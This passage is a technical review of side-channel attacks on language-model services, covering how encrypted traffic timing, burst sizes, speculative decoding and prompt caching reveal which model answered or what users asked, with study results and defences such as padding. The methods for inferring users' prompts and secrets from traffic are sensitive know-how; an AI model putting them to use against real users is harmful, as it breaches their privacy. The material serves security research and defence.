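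*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes a later method, NightVision, that tries to estimate a model's size from timing anyway. The method learns how response time grows with size on known models and applies this relation to an unknown one. The basic version ignores differences in inference software and accelerators, but the paper adds an extension for cases where the known models ran on different hardware from the target.

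Other customers' requests also add noise. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which compares providers of the same open models, lists queueing, request batching and network delay among the influences on response time. *Time Will Tell* (2024) indicates how large the noise can be. The correlation between the number of tokens in an answer and the time it took was at least 0.987 for open models on a local machine, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The paper suggests that speculative decoding or measures to raise the server's throughput may explain the lower correlation.

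Noise from request batching is often a reason to distrust laboratory results on timing. In this study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were already serving many users at once when the team made its recordings, so the classifier's scores of 71% to 85% include the effect of that noise.

Identifying a model by the time between its tokens may work only when the server is about as busy as usual. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) compared the same open models on shared and dedicated machines rented from the provider Together AI, and found that response times varied less on the dedicated ones. A classifier trained on the shared machines could therefore mistake the same model on a dedicated machine for a different one. A sudden rise in a model's popularity might have a similar effect.

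The ten commercial models all date from 2024 or earlier, and their vendors have since released newer ones, so anyone using the method today has to record new references. That takes only about 50 minutes of streaming per model. But the references may need replacing whenever a vendor changes its accelerators, its inference software or the format of its stream, any of which it can do without telling its customers. The test on another day gives little idea of how long a set of references would last.

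## The 2026 benchmark of encrypted model traffic

Alhazbi and colleagues gave their classifier packet timing and packet sizes together, so their scores don't show how much each contributed. Pouryousef and colleagues scored the two separately in their 2026 benchmark, and timing was the weaker clue. The strongest clue was the way packets cluster into bursts, though part of that pattern may come from the server's message format rather than the models.

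### Sixty thousand answers

The team downloaded ten open models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The models have about 3 to 15 billion parameters and use Llama, Phi or Qwen architectures. The team ran them on its own server with two Nvidia H100 accelerators and gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. It recorded 100 fresh sessions for every pairing of prompt and model, or 60,000 in total.

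A program kept only the time, size and direction of the packets in each recording and calculated 176 statistics from them. Eight had the same value in every recording, which left 168 features. The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Training builds each tree from a random part of the data, as a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the average gap between packets is below 30 ms.

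The team divided the prompts into five groups of 12, trained the classifier on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been the test group. This kept the test prompts out of the training data. Otherwise, the classifier could have learned, for example, how long each model's answer to the puzzle about unmatched socks usually is, which would not help an observer who doesn't know what the user asked.

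The abstract reports a balanced accuracy of 97.7% for identifying the model, against 10% for random guessing, but the paper doesn't describe the experiment behind that number. The detailed feature study reports 95.7%, or 574 correct out of 600 recordings, with one recording per model and prompt. The abstract's figures are also higher than the body's for identifying the category of a prompt (76.7% against 67.4%) and what a group of cooperating AI agents is working on (90.7% against 86.0%). The abstract may describe a different version of the data, and the lower figures are safer to use because the paper describes the method behind them.

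### Which features did the work

The team sorted the 168 features into six families and trained the classifier twice for each family, once on that family alone and once on the other five.

| Feature family | Features | Accuracy with this family alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Ordering of packets | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
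| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| All features | 168 | 95.7% | |

Timing alone identified the model two times in three, under conditions that favoured timing. The team recorded the traffic at the client's end of the connection, and the models and the recording software ran on the same server, so the network could not have added much jitter. The result supports the suspicion that packet sizes helped identify the models in the earlier timing study, although the two experiments used different servers and models.

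Burst features alone did almost as well as the whole set. Removing them lowered accuracy, while removing any other family left it the same or slightly higher. The largest rise, from removing the rate features, was ten recordings in 600 and is probably noise. The burst family is also by far the largest, and the team warns that single-family scores are not a like-for-like comparison.

Pouryousef and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that a defence hiding only packet sizes, or only timing, would leave the main leak open. Removing packet-size features from the classifier's input doesn't change the traffic, and the burst features still contain size information because a burst's size is the sum of its packets' sizes. A server that padded every message to the same length would change both sets of features. The team tested neither padding nor token grouping. McDonald and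 Bar Or tested both against an attack that guesses a prompt's topic, and found that both weakened the attack without stopping it.

### What a burst adds to an average

In the benchmark, a burst is the longest possible run of consecutive data-carrying packets in one direction. A burst of packets $p_i, \dots, p_j$ has a total size, a packet count and a duration, $t_j - t_i$. The features describe how these three values vary over a recording and how far apart the bursts are.

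Suppose that two servers both send packets of 100 bytes. One sends a packet every 30 ms, and the other sends two packets together every 60 ms. Over a minute, they have the same average packet size, average gap, packet rate and total volume. Looking at bursts separates them immediately, because the first server's output comes in lots of 100 bytes and the second's in lots of 200. (The spread of the gaps would separate them too. This kind of overlap is why the classifier could do without the timing features once it had the burst features.)

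Bursts also recover some of the size information lost when the network splits a long message into full-sized packets and a remainder. Full-sized packets look alike whichever model wrote the text, but adding up the packet sizes in a burst gives the size of the original message.

Burst sizes were the best clue and total volume was the worst, which is hard to explain if a burst ends only when the direction changes. While an answer streams, the client normally sends back only empty acknowledgements, which don't count as data. Under that definition, the whole answer should therefore be a single burst, and its size should be no more informative than the total volume. Perhaps the program also splits bursts at pauses, in which case each streamed message would be roughly one burst. Or perhaps the server sent short messages outside the answer, for example while setting up the connection.

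### Measuring the leak in bits

A classifier's accuracy depends on the classifier as well as on the traffic. The team therefore also estimated the mutual information between the traffic features $X$ and the model's identity $M$,

$$I(X;M) = H(M) - H(M\mid X).$$

Here $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about the model before seeing any traffic, and $H(M\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With ten equally likely models, $H(M) = \log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, slightly more than three yes-or-no answers can provide.

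The method comes from *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017), which introduced a tool for measuring how much encrypted web traffic reveals about the site somebody is visiting. The program estimates, for each model $m$, how likely each feature value $x$ is, written $p(x\mid m)$. It then draws 5,000 random samples and averages

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x\mid m)}{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m'} p(x\mid m')}.$$

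A value that only one of the ten models produces contributes 3.32 bits. A value that two models produce equally often and the others never produce contributes 2.32 bits, and a value that all ten produce equally often contributes nothing.

The team applied this to 59 features of the server's packets only and trained a random forest on the same features for comparison:

| Features of the response | Estimated leak (bits of 3.32) | Accuracy |
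|---|---|---|
| Bytes per burst | 3.02 | 86.9% |
| Time between packets | 1.68 | 59.4% |
| Rate | 1.25 | 31.7% |

Burst bytes therefore leave about 0.30 bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on the error rate $P_e$ of any classifier that uses the same features:

$$H(M\mid X) \le h_2(P_e) + P_e\log_2 9.$$

The term $h_2(P_e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last term allows for uncertainty about which of the nine other models answered if the guess is wrong. At an error rate of 3%, the right-hand side is 0.19 + 0.10 = 0.29 bits, just short of 0.30, so even the best possible classifier would be wrong at least 3% of the time. The random forest was wrong 13% of the time, well above this minimum. Pouryousef and colleagues attribute the gap to the looseness of the inequality and to errors in estimating the leak from limited data.

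The inequality also implies that burst bytes carry at least 2.3 bits, because a classifier with an error rate of 13% can leave at most about 0.98 bits unresolved. The 3.02-bit estimate is less certain, since the team combined features as if they were independent for any given model. Two features that always rise and fall together, each favouring a model by 4 to 1, would then count as evidence of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The team removed near-duplicate features, but milder overlaps remained and could have inflated the estimate.

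Packet sizes identified the model only 23.4% of the time in this analysis, against 87.8% in the feature study, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The filter for near-duplicates may have removed the most informative packet sizes because a burst feature already contained them, or the difference may be due to the feature study including the client's own packets. If those packets made the difference, something in the requests must have varied with the model, and the classifier was partly recognising the data sent with the question instead of the answer.

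### A burst size that hardly changed

The size of the smallest burst from the server probably explains much of the success of burst bytes. For each model, this size had an interquartile range of zero, so at least half of the recordings shared exactly the same value. Across the ten models there were eight different values.

If a number like that never varied within a model, an observer could use it to identify six or seven of the ten models outright and guess among the rest. That would give an accuracy of 80% and a leak of about 2.9 bits. All the burst-byte features together did not do much better, reaching 86.9% and 3.02 bits.

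Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the constant size reflects records that the serving software adds to handle streaming, end the answer or carry metadata. They don't investigate further because the traffic is encrypted, but they ran the server themselves, so they could have looked at the messages before encryption.

The model's name is a plausible cause, because OpenAI-style messages normally repeat it in every chunk, but nobody has tested this inference. OpenAI's *Streaming events* specifies that every chunk of an answer has the same identifier. Ray, a framework for serving models, has a compatible format with fields for an identifier, an object type and a creation time.

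The names of the ten models, as the paper prints them, range from 10 characters (XtraGPT-3B) to 25 (AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B) and have eight different lengths. Three have exactly 20 characters: Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B and Typhoon2-8B-Instruct. In most of its errors, the classifier confused the first two with each other. Only three of the 45 possible pairs of models share a name length, so a random pair would do so one time in 15. The models also belong to only three families. Models in a family often share a vocabulary and end-of-answer markers, so eight different sizes are more likely to come from something set separately for each model.

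There are also good reasons for doubt. Ten names of 10 to 25 characters would typically have seven or eight different lengths anyway, so that match is weak evidence. The server may also have used different names from those in the paper. And the median request for a mathematics prompt was only 77.5 bytes after encryption. OpenAI's request format needs more than 60 bytes for the field names and a short model name, which would leave less than 17.5 bytes for the question and the encryption overhead. The benchmark's server probably used a more compact format of its own, which may not have repeated the model name in its answers.

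The team has released its code and data, so others can test whether name length affects the classifier by serving one model under two names of different lengths. If the classifier treats it as two models, the reported accuracy reflects less how models behave and more how one laboratory labelled its messages.

### Two models built on Qwen3-14B

Two of the ten models share an architecture and a size. Qwen3-14B-Base is Alibaba's model after general training on text, and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B is a version trained further on scientific reasoning. The classifier recognised all 60 of the base model's recordings and 58 of MegaScience's 60 (96.7%).

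The two models should take about the same time per token on the same machine, since they do the same amount of computing. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to what the models write. Further training changes the length, layout and wording of the answers, which changes the sizes and order of the messages because the server streams each piece of text in its own message. By contrast, Phi-4-Mini and LLMTwin have different architectures but are sometimes mistaken for each other. The team concludes that the traffic identifies the deployed serving system and not the architecture alone.

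The Qwen pair supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Further training changes the weights, so the two are different models regardless of what serves them. Showing that the serving system matters would have required running one model in two ways, but the main experiment used the same hardware for all ten models. The pair is also fairly easy to tell apart. A base model has had no training as an assistant and often just continues the text it receives, while a model trained to reason about science is more likely to answer the question. Two successive releases of one chat assistant should be harder to tell apart. If the message wrapper included the model's name, the Qwen models would also have been easy to separate by name length, since their names have 14 and 21 characters.

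Comparing the benchmark with the earlier timing study gives better evidence for the serving-system explanation. In the earlier study, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters took 4.4 ms per token on a consumer graphics card. The benchmark ran a model of the same architecture and size on a much more powerful accelerator, yet none of its ten models had a median gap between response packets below about 19 ms. Slower inference software, several tokens per message or several simultaneous requests could explain the longer gaps. Whatever the cause, timing references from one laboratory would not work in the other.

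The inference software also affects the wrapper. In *vLLM vs SGLang for gpt-oss-120b*, Wang captured the output of one OpenAI model on two popular inference programs. Both programs advertise compatibility with OpenAI's format, but their streamed messages were not byte-identical. A classifier that relies on exact burst sizes might not recognise a model after its provider switches programs.

### New prompts, temperatures and candidates

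Rewriting the prompts did the most damage to the classifier. The team wrapped each prompt in extra instructions, before and after the original text, without changing what it asked for. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. (The starting point is lower than in the feature study, perhaps because this experiment divided the prompts into four groups and not five.)

This result also counts against the idea that the classifier relies mostly on a fixed label. Extra instructions don't change the length of a model's name, so a classifier that used only a constant burst size should have stayed about 80% accurate. The random forest evidently also relied on features that changed with the wording of the answers. With the model fixed, a classifier that used only the server's packets identified the category of the user's prompt 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. Because the prompt and the model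 both affect the same packets, a new style of prompt can look like a new model.

Changing the temperature had a smaller and less regular effect. Accuracy was 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5. These figures would roughly fit a loss that grows steadily with distance from the training temperature, if that temperature was somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The team says only that the effect depends on the prompt and the answer. Temperature is a setting, not part of the weights, so this is the benchmark's only direct evidence that the same model leaves a different trace when served differently.

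The team presents prompt rewriting and temperature changes as light defences that weaken the attack but don't remove it. In both tests the classifier had trained on traffic with the original prompts and a fixed temperature. An attacker who expected variation could include it in the training data, which might restore accuracy. But real users vary their prompts far more than the team did, even when they aren't trying to defend themselves, so 69.5% may be a more realistic figure than 95.7% for an ordinary eavesdropper.

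The number of candidates mattered less. For this test the team added ten more models. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with twenty, while blind guessing would have fallen from 20% to 5%. The error rate rose about fivefold, from 1.5% to 7.8%, for four times as many models. The baseline, which used only 35 aggregate statistics of timing and packet size, did much worse, with 48.8% accuracy for twenty models. The paper doesn't give the source of these 35 features. Their number is close to the 36 used by Alhazbi and colleagues, but the baseline's result doesn't measure how well that earlier method would have done.

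### One server and sixty prompts

The test kept some prompts out of the training data, but each model's training and test recordings apparently all came from one installation on one server. The classifier could therefore have recognized a model partly by peculiarities of that installation, such as its name, settings or accelerator. A fairer test would train on one installation of each model and test on another, preferably with different hardware and software.

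The recordings also never crossed the open internet. In the earlier study, something between Qatar and Sweden seems to have combined many tokens into each packet. This would leave the answer intact but change every burst size, including the constant ones, so a classifier trained on the benchmark's recordings would probably fail on that traffic. The team also assumed that the observer knows where each exchange begins and ends. These boundaries are easy to find with one prompt per fresh session, but harder when a person sends several messages over the same connection while other programs use it.

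The benchmark's 60 scripted prompts don't reproduce the variety of real users' behaviour. They include no follow-up questions and no long conversations, in which the model has more text to process before each answer. Research on website fingerprinting, which guesses the site a person is visiting from encrypted traffic, suggests that this limitation matters. Song, Mekala and colleagues (2026) report in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* that gains made on scripted browser traffic don't carry over to modern interactive websites, because scripts fail to reproduce that variety.

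All the accuracy figures also come from closed-world tests. A random forest could easily abstain when too small a share of its trees vote for the winning model, since that share is a rough measure of confidence. Setting the threshold would require recordings of models outside the training set. The team could have trained on its original ten models and tested on the ten it added later, but it reports no such experiment.

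## Timing patterns from speculative decoding

A model is easiest to identify by its timing when it takes about the same time to produce each token. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed models up, makes the timing less regular because the server produces tokens in groups whose size depends on how predictable the text is. Security researchers have used the resulting pattern to work out what users asked, but it is much less clear what the pattern reveals about the model.

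### Guessing four tokens and checking them at once

A language model can check several proposed tokens in about the time it needs to write one, because it can score them all in parallel. In speculative decoding, a drafter, often a much smaller model, proposes the next few tokens. The main model scores them in one pass, then accepts or rejects them from left to right. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that the main model discards the first token it rejects and everything after it. According to *PEARL* (2024), the main model replaces the rejected token with one of its own or, if it has accepted every proposal, adds an extra token.

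Suppose an answer so far reads "The capital of France" and the drafter proposes four tokens at a time:

| Pass | Drafter proposes | Main model | Client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is / Paris / , / which | Accepts three, replaces "which" with "a" | 4 tokens |
| 2 | city / on / the / Seine | Accepts all four, adds "with" | 5 tokens |
| 3 | a / population / of / about | Rejects "a", writes "roughly" | 1 token |

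The client has received ten tokens after three passes of the main model. With $k$ proposals per pass, each group has between 1 and $k+1$ tokens, one more than the number accepted, so the group's size shows how accurate the proposals were.

When the main model samples at random, it keeps a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $q$ is the probability the drafter gave the token and $p$ is the probability the main model gives it. A token that the drafter rated at 60% and the main model at 30% is therefore kept half the time. If the main model rejects a token, it samples a replacement from the tokens that the drafter underrated, in proportion to $\max(0, p-q)$. These rules give the text exactly the distribution it would have had without a drafter. A poor drafter therefore slows the answer but doesn't reduce its quality, and the finished text doesn't show which drafter the server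 used.

If the server sends each group of tokens as one message, larger groups make longer messages. If it sends the tokens separately, a group appears as a long gap followed by several very short gaps.

### Why predictable text comes in larger groups

If the main model accepts each proposal with the same probability $\alpha$, the average group size is

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}.$$

With four proposed tokens, each step produces an average of 4.1 tokens at an acceptance probability of 90% and 1.9 at 50%. A small model can match a large one when only one continuation is plausible, as in counting, but matches it less often when the next word depends on reasoning or taste.

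*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) measured this effect on OpenAI's models by timing the first 100 tokens of answers to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. The GPT-4 Turbo preview that followed was about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy ones as on the hard ones. OpenAI had evidently introduced a technique that saves work on easy text, though the timing doesn't show whether it was speculative decoding.

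*When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares drafters on ten sets of test questions, ranked by how uncertain the main model was about its next token. With Alibaba's Qwen3-4B as the main model, the drafter DFlash produced 4.73 tokens per pass on the more predictable half and 3.23 on the other. Two sets of programming tasks were at opposite ends of the ranking, so the subject of a conversation is a poor guide to how predictable the text is.

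Higher uncertainty doesn't always mean lower acceptance either. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026), ordinary chat had both the highest uncertainty and the highest acceptance of four kinds of text. The drafting in that experiment was weak, however, and only chat averaged more than one accepted token per pass, at 1.065. Large groups show that the drafter predicted the text well, which need not mean that the main model was certain about it.

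### Two requests to GPT-3.5

Carlini and Nasr then tested whether somebody recording encrypted traffic could tell two requests apart. They sent GPT-3.5 either "generate the first 50 numbers" or "generate 50 random numbers", 250 times each, and fitted a statistical model to the delays between packets. On 500 further queries, it identified the right request 94.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It could answer over half of the queries with no errors if it skipped the rest. GPT-3.5 was the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models they tried.

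Sequential and random numbers arrived with similar timing until about the fiftieth token. After that, the sequential numbers came in a pattern of a delay followed by two very fast tokens, while the timing of the random numbers stayed the same. Carlini and Nasr took this as a sign that the server had switched to another way of generating text.

Against Claude 3 Opus, the attack at first succeeded only 60% of the time. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so packets didn't always match tokens one to one. But like DeepSeek's API, the server repeated its wrapper (about 150 bytes) for every token, so packet size revealed the number of tokens. Once this was corrected for, the attack succeeded every time.

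Carlini and Nasr acknowledge that telling two known requests apart is easy. They also tried to distinguish medical questions from programming questions on open models with five speed-up techniques, and accuracy was between 89.5% and 99.8% after a conversation of about ten messages. On the ChatGPT website, a classifier that used both packet sizes and timing identified the topic of single messages 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o.

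### Fifty medical questions

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tried the harder task of identifying which of 50 questions had been put to a medical chatbot. They recorded the size of each group of tokens, or the packet size as a substitute. They trained a random forest on up to 30 recordings of each question and tested it on five new recordings of each, 250 in all. They tried four kinds of speculative decoding, each with a different main model. The table gives the accuracy at two temperatures. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

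| Scheme | Where the guesses come from | Main model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of 120,000 earlier conversations | Vicuna 7B | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model, TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 2 7B | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences from the model's own recent output | TinyLlama 1.1B | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | Extra layers trained on top of the main model | Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 24.0% |

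At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the groups fall in nearly the same places. At a higher temperature, the answers vary more and the pattern is less repeatable. With REST, the pattern stayed almost as repeatable, perhaps because the phrases in its store match so much of an answer that small changes don't matter.

The attacker must know the exact wording of all 50 questions to get these results. When ChatGPT rephrased the test questions, accuracy fell to at most 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST, which is still far above chance.

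The EAGLE test is the most realistic because the server was a rented machine running the inference program vLLM, more than 1,500 miles from the client. Wei and colleagues also used it to compare packet sizes with timing alone. When they changed vLLM to send each token separately, as ChatGPT did, a classifier using only the time between packets identified the question 14.4% of the time, compared with 77.6% for packet sizes. Adding random delays to imitate a busy server reduced the timing classifier's accuracy to 6.4% but did not affect the size-based attack, because delays don't change packet sizes. A server that was really busy could change packet sizes, though, if it shortened its drafts to save work.

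### What hiding the groups costs

Padding every token to the same length, a natural response to the attack by Weiss and colleagues, doesn't hide how many tokens a packet contains. At temperature 0.3, Wei and colleagues could still identify the question about 40–50% of the time for LADE and 80% for BiLD. They therefore tested defences that hide the size of the whole group, at a temperature of 0.8:

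| Defence | LADE | BiLD | REST | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 49.2% | 100% | |
| Up to 48 random bytes per packet | 3.6% | 4.8% | 27.2% | 5 to 8 times as much text data |
| Every packet padded to 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2% | 2% | 230 times as much text data |
| Output of 20 passes sent together | 9.2% | 11.2% | 52% | Text appears in slower, larger pieces |

(The last row gives the lowest scores from two sets of questions, with slightly more training data.)

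The factor of 230 overstates how much padding would enlarge a whole message, because it counts only the text and not the wrapper around it. It implies an average of about 4.5 bytes of text per packet. With a 150-byte wrapper, like the one around Claude's tokens, padding would enlarge the message from about 154 bytes to 1,174, or less than eightfold.

Carlini and Nasr proposed sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. In their estimates for GPT-4o, an interval of 10 milliseconds added almost no delay but increased the data sent by 50% to 300%. An interval of 80 milliseconds kept the increase below 10% and delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Even spacing would also hide a model's characteristic speed if the provider used the same interval for all its models.

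### From prompts to models

These attacks compare different requests to one known model. *Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani et al., 2025) formalizes the comparison with an indistinguishability test for interactive services. In such a test, an attacker sees the traffic from one of two possible inputs and guesses which it was, and the service fails if the attacker can do clearly better than chance. Wei and colleagues cite the study as another demonstration that traffic reveals private attributes in medical and financial applications.

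One could run the same kind of test on models by sending the same prompts to two of them and trying to tell from the traffic which one answered. No published experiment appears to have identified a model or a drafter from its speculation pattern. Carlini and Nasr suggested identifying the speed-up technique as future work. Two years later, *Speedbumps* (2026), a paper on slowing down speculative decoding, still describes their study and Wei and colleagues' study as showing leaks about users' queries.

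Wei and colleagues came closest by recovering two settings of LADE. They asked the model to repeat the letter "A" 60 times, which is so predictable that the groups should reach their maximum size. The maximum was 3, 4 and 5 tokens when $N$, which sets the length of the stored sequences, was 4, 5 and 6 respectively.

They found the number of continuations that LADE stores for each word by asking for several sentences beginning "I run". With two or three such sentences, the guesses after "run" were right. With four, they failed every time, because the store held only three continuations. But the team already knew that the server used LADE, which an outsider would first have to work out.

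Response timing may help identify the model as well as its speculative decoding settings. The largest group of tokens gives the draft length, the spread of group sizes suggests the scheme, and the acceptance rate indicates how closely the drafter matches the main model. Some developers release a drafter with their model, so recognising the drafter might narrow down the model. According to Zhou and colleagues, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro uses DFlash in its fast mode and DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes with a drafter called DSpark.

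But Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning comes with both DFlash and DSpark, so recognising DSpark would leave models from at least two developers as candidates. Failing to recognise it wouldn't rule out either developer's models, since an operator can use a different drafter or none.

### How distinctive are the drafters?

The largest group of tokens is a weak sign because operators can set its size. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of drafter in vLLM. Nearly all of them proposed three tokens per pass, so their largest possible group was four tokens. *AdaSpec* (2025) describes a server that adjusts the draft length to its load, which would make the largest group change during the day.

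The spread of group sizes looks more promising. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 20 proposals per pass and compared learned drafters with n-gram drafters, which have no model of their own and copy phrases that have already appeared in the prompt or the answer. Most of the n-gram drafter's groups were short, but some had more than 15 tokens, typically where the model was repeating code. Group sizes with EAGLE, a learned drafter, were steadier, usually two to four tokens.

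With three proposals per pass, the long runs would arrive as a series of four-token groups, and much of this contrast would disappear. The measurement also exaggerates how often a client would see a long run. Liu and colleagues advanced only one token after each pass, so a copied phrase of 15 tokens could count as a group of 15, then 14, then 13, although a client would receive it only once.

Even with long drafts, the average group sizes of different drafting methods overlap. In a code-editing test with Llama 3 70B, the average per request was mostly between 2.7 and 7.4 tokens for EAGLE, 1.1 and 15.0 for n-gram drafting, and 5.6 and 18.3 for a separate small model, so an average of six tokens would fit any of them.

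The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. In the same study, Llama 3 70B accepted about 76% of the proposals from a one-billion-parameter drafter, and Qwen3-8B accepted about 81% of those from a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter. If these are shares of all the proposed tokens, two quite different pairs of models produced groups of nearly the same average size, 3.3 and 3.4 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues' results show that the text can matter much more than the drafter. On the more predictable questions, six drafters for Qwen3-4B, all with the same draft length and trained on the same data, averaged between 4.73 and 5.04 tokens per pass. That range of 0.31 is about a fifth of the difference between easy and hard questions for DFlash alone. An observer who doesn't know the text could hardly tell those drafters apart by their averages. A paying client could send the same prompts to each candidate,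 which would remove most of the text's influence.

But Zhou and colleagues also found that the training data has a large effect. On one set of school mathematics problems, the gap in speed-up between the fastest and slowest of four drafting methods, measured in multiples of the main model's normal speed, was 4.60 in the developers' own reports and 2.84 when the team ran the released drafters in the same software. After the team retrained all four on the same data, the gap was 1.53. Whether two drafters behave alike therefore depends on their training data as well as their design.

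A drafter occasionally leaves a distinctive pattern. For Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 0.92, 0.68 and 0.38 for the first, second and third proposed tokens. Zhipu had released only the drafting component trained to predict the first token, so the server had to reuse it for the others. Such a steep fall might be easy to recognise, but it would identify the public release rather than the model in general. The same model would presumably show a gentler fall if Zhipu runs it with all its drafting components.

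### Questions that only one model can answer

A client might learn more from requests that a particular drafter gets wrong. Carlini and Nasr used a related method to steal a secret number from a prompt. They looked for yes-or-no questions about the number that a main model with seven billion parameters could answer but its small drafter could not. If the main model rejected the drafter's first token, the second token came late. Simple wording produced a usable difference only 56.2% of the time, but the rate reached 97.2% after GPT-4o rephrased the question over several rounds. The drafter always answered "no" to the final version.

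A tester could collect questions that one public small model answers correctly and another doesn't, then see which ones slow the service down. That would be evidence about which model is the drafter, but nobody has reported trying it. It wouldn't work with an n-gram drafter, which doesn't answer questions.

A tester can also estimate how often a given main model would accept a given drafter's tokens. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out that this requires only token probabilities, which many services return. If services return them for both models, the estimate could replace a recording of the two working together.

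Some servers may supply the pattern directly. NVIDIA's *per request speculative decoding acceptance* describes vLLM's per-request reports, which include the configured number of proposals and, at the most detailed level, how many the main model accepted at each step. An operator has to choose to pass these reports on, and a dishonest reseller could alter them.

### Old timing references

Speculative decoding changes a model's speed without changing the model. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for estimating the performance of AI hardware, calculates an average inter-token time for Llama 3.1 70B of 43.15 ms without speculation and 20.53 ms with an eight-billion-parameter drafter. A classifier trained on the slower speed might well mistake the faster service for a smaller model.

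Speculative decoding also changes the spacing between tokens. Suppose a model takes 45 ms for every token, and its operator then adds a drafter so that the server produces three tokens every 60 ms. If the server sends them separately, the gaps become 60, 0 and 0 ms. The average gap falls to 20 ms, and the standard deviation rises from almost zero to 28 ms. The burstiness measure that Alhazbi and colleagues used would rise from near −1 to about 0.17.

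If the server sends the three tokens together, the gaps between packets grow from 45 to 60 ms. An observer who assumed one token per packet would think the service had slowed down, although it had become more than twice as fast.

The benefit of speculation often shrinks as the server gets busier, according to *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, Shavit and colleagues, 2026). In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, EAGLE made Llama 3.1 8B 1.73 times as fast when the server handled one request at a time, but only 1.21 times as fast with 128 requests at once, so a single reference timing would not cover both conditions.

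Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers to recognise requests to four models from response delays, and reused them for a month. The attack on the two Claude models worked throughout. On GPT-4 Turbo it weakened slowly. On GPT-3.5 it worked well for about a month, then accuracy suddenly dropped to chance. They suspected that OpenAI had changed how it served the model, but couldn't tell what had changed. Although these classifiers recognised requests rather than models, a reference for identifying GPT-3.5 by the same delays might have failed at the same time.

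The time between groups may be a steadier measure than the time between tokens, because the main model does about the same work in each pass however many tokens it accepts. But it also includes the drafter's time. For Qwen3-8B on an otherwise idle server, Liu and colleagues found that drafting took 47% of the time and the main model's pass 42%, so a full step lasted more than twice as long as the pass alone. For Llama 3 70B, drafting took 21% and the pass 72%, so a full step lasted about 1.4 times as long as the pass. Because this ratio differs between models, a tester couldn't correct old references by a single factor and would have to record each model again with its new drafter.

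## Timing patterns from prompt caching

Many providers store some of the computation from processing a prompt, so the response to a later prompt that begins the same way starts sooner. Anyone who can send prompts can test for this speed-up by timing the first token, and in one case the speed-up revealed an unpublished fact about a model's design.

### What the server keeps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at every layer. To process a token, the model compares it with the keys of other tokens and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. With prompt caching, the server keeps a prompt's keys and values after answering it. If the next prompt starts with the same tokens, the server loads the stored keys and values and computes only the rest.

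Prompt caching shortens the time to first token, the wait before an answer begins. It does not change the gaps between later tokens, so it hardly affects fingerprints that rely on timing during generation.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the time saved by prompt caching for a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 accelerator. Computing one prompt token takes about 0.045 ms at best, while loading its stored keys and values takes about 0.00035 ms. Caching a thousand tokens would therefore save about 45 ms, or about 450 ms for a model with 70 billion parameters.

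Song and colleagues then timed eleven commercial services in August 2024, using prompts of 200 to 2,000 tokens. Seven answered repeated prompts faster, typically by several hundred milliseconds. The wait for a new prompt grew almost linearly with its length, while the wait for a repeated one stayed the same regardless of length. To check that services were not simply replaying stored answers, the team set a high temperature and confirmed that the answers differed. They wanted to recover other people's prompts, not identify models, but their measurements show that a client can detect prompt caching.

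### An audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used a statistical test to detect caching from response times. To try to produce a cache hit, they sent a prompt and then timed another with the same beginning. To try to produce a miss, they timed a prompt of new random text. If a provider doesn't cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution.

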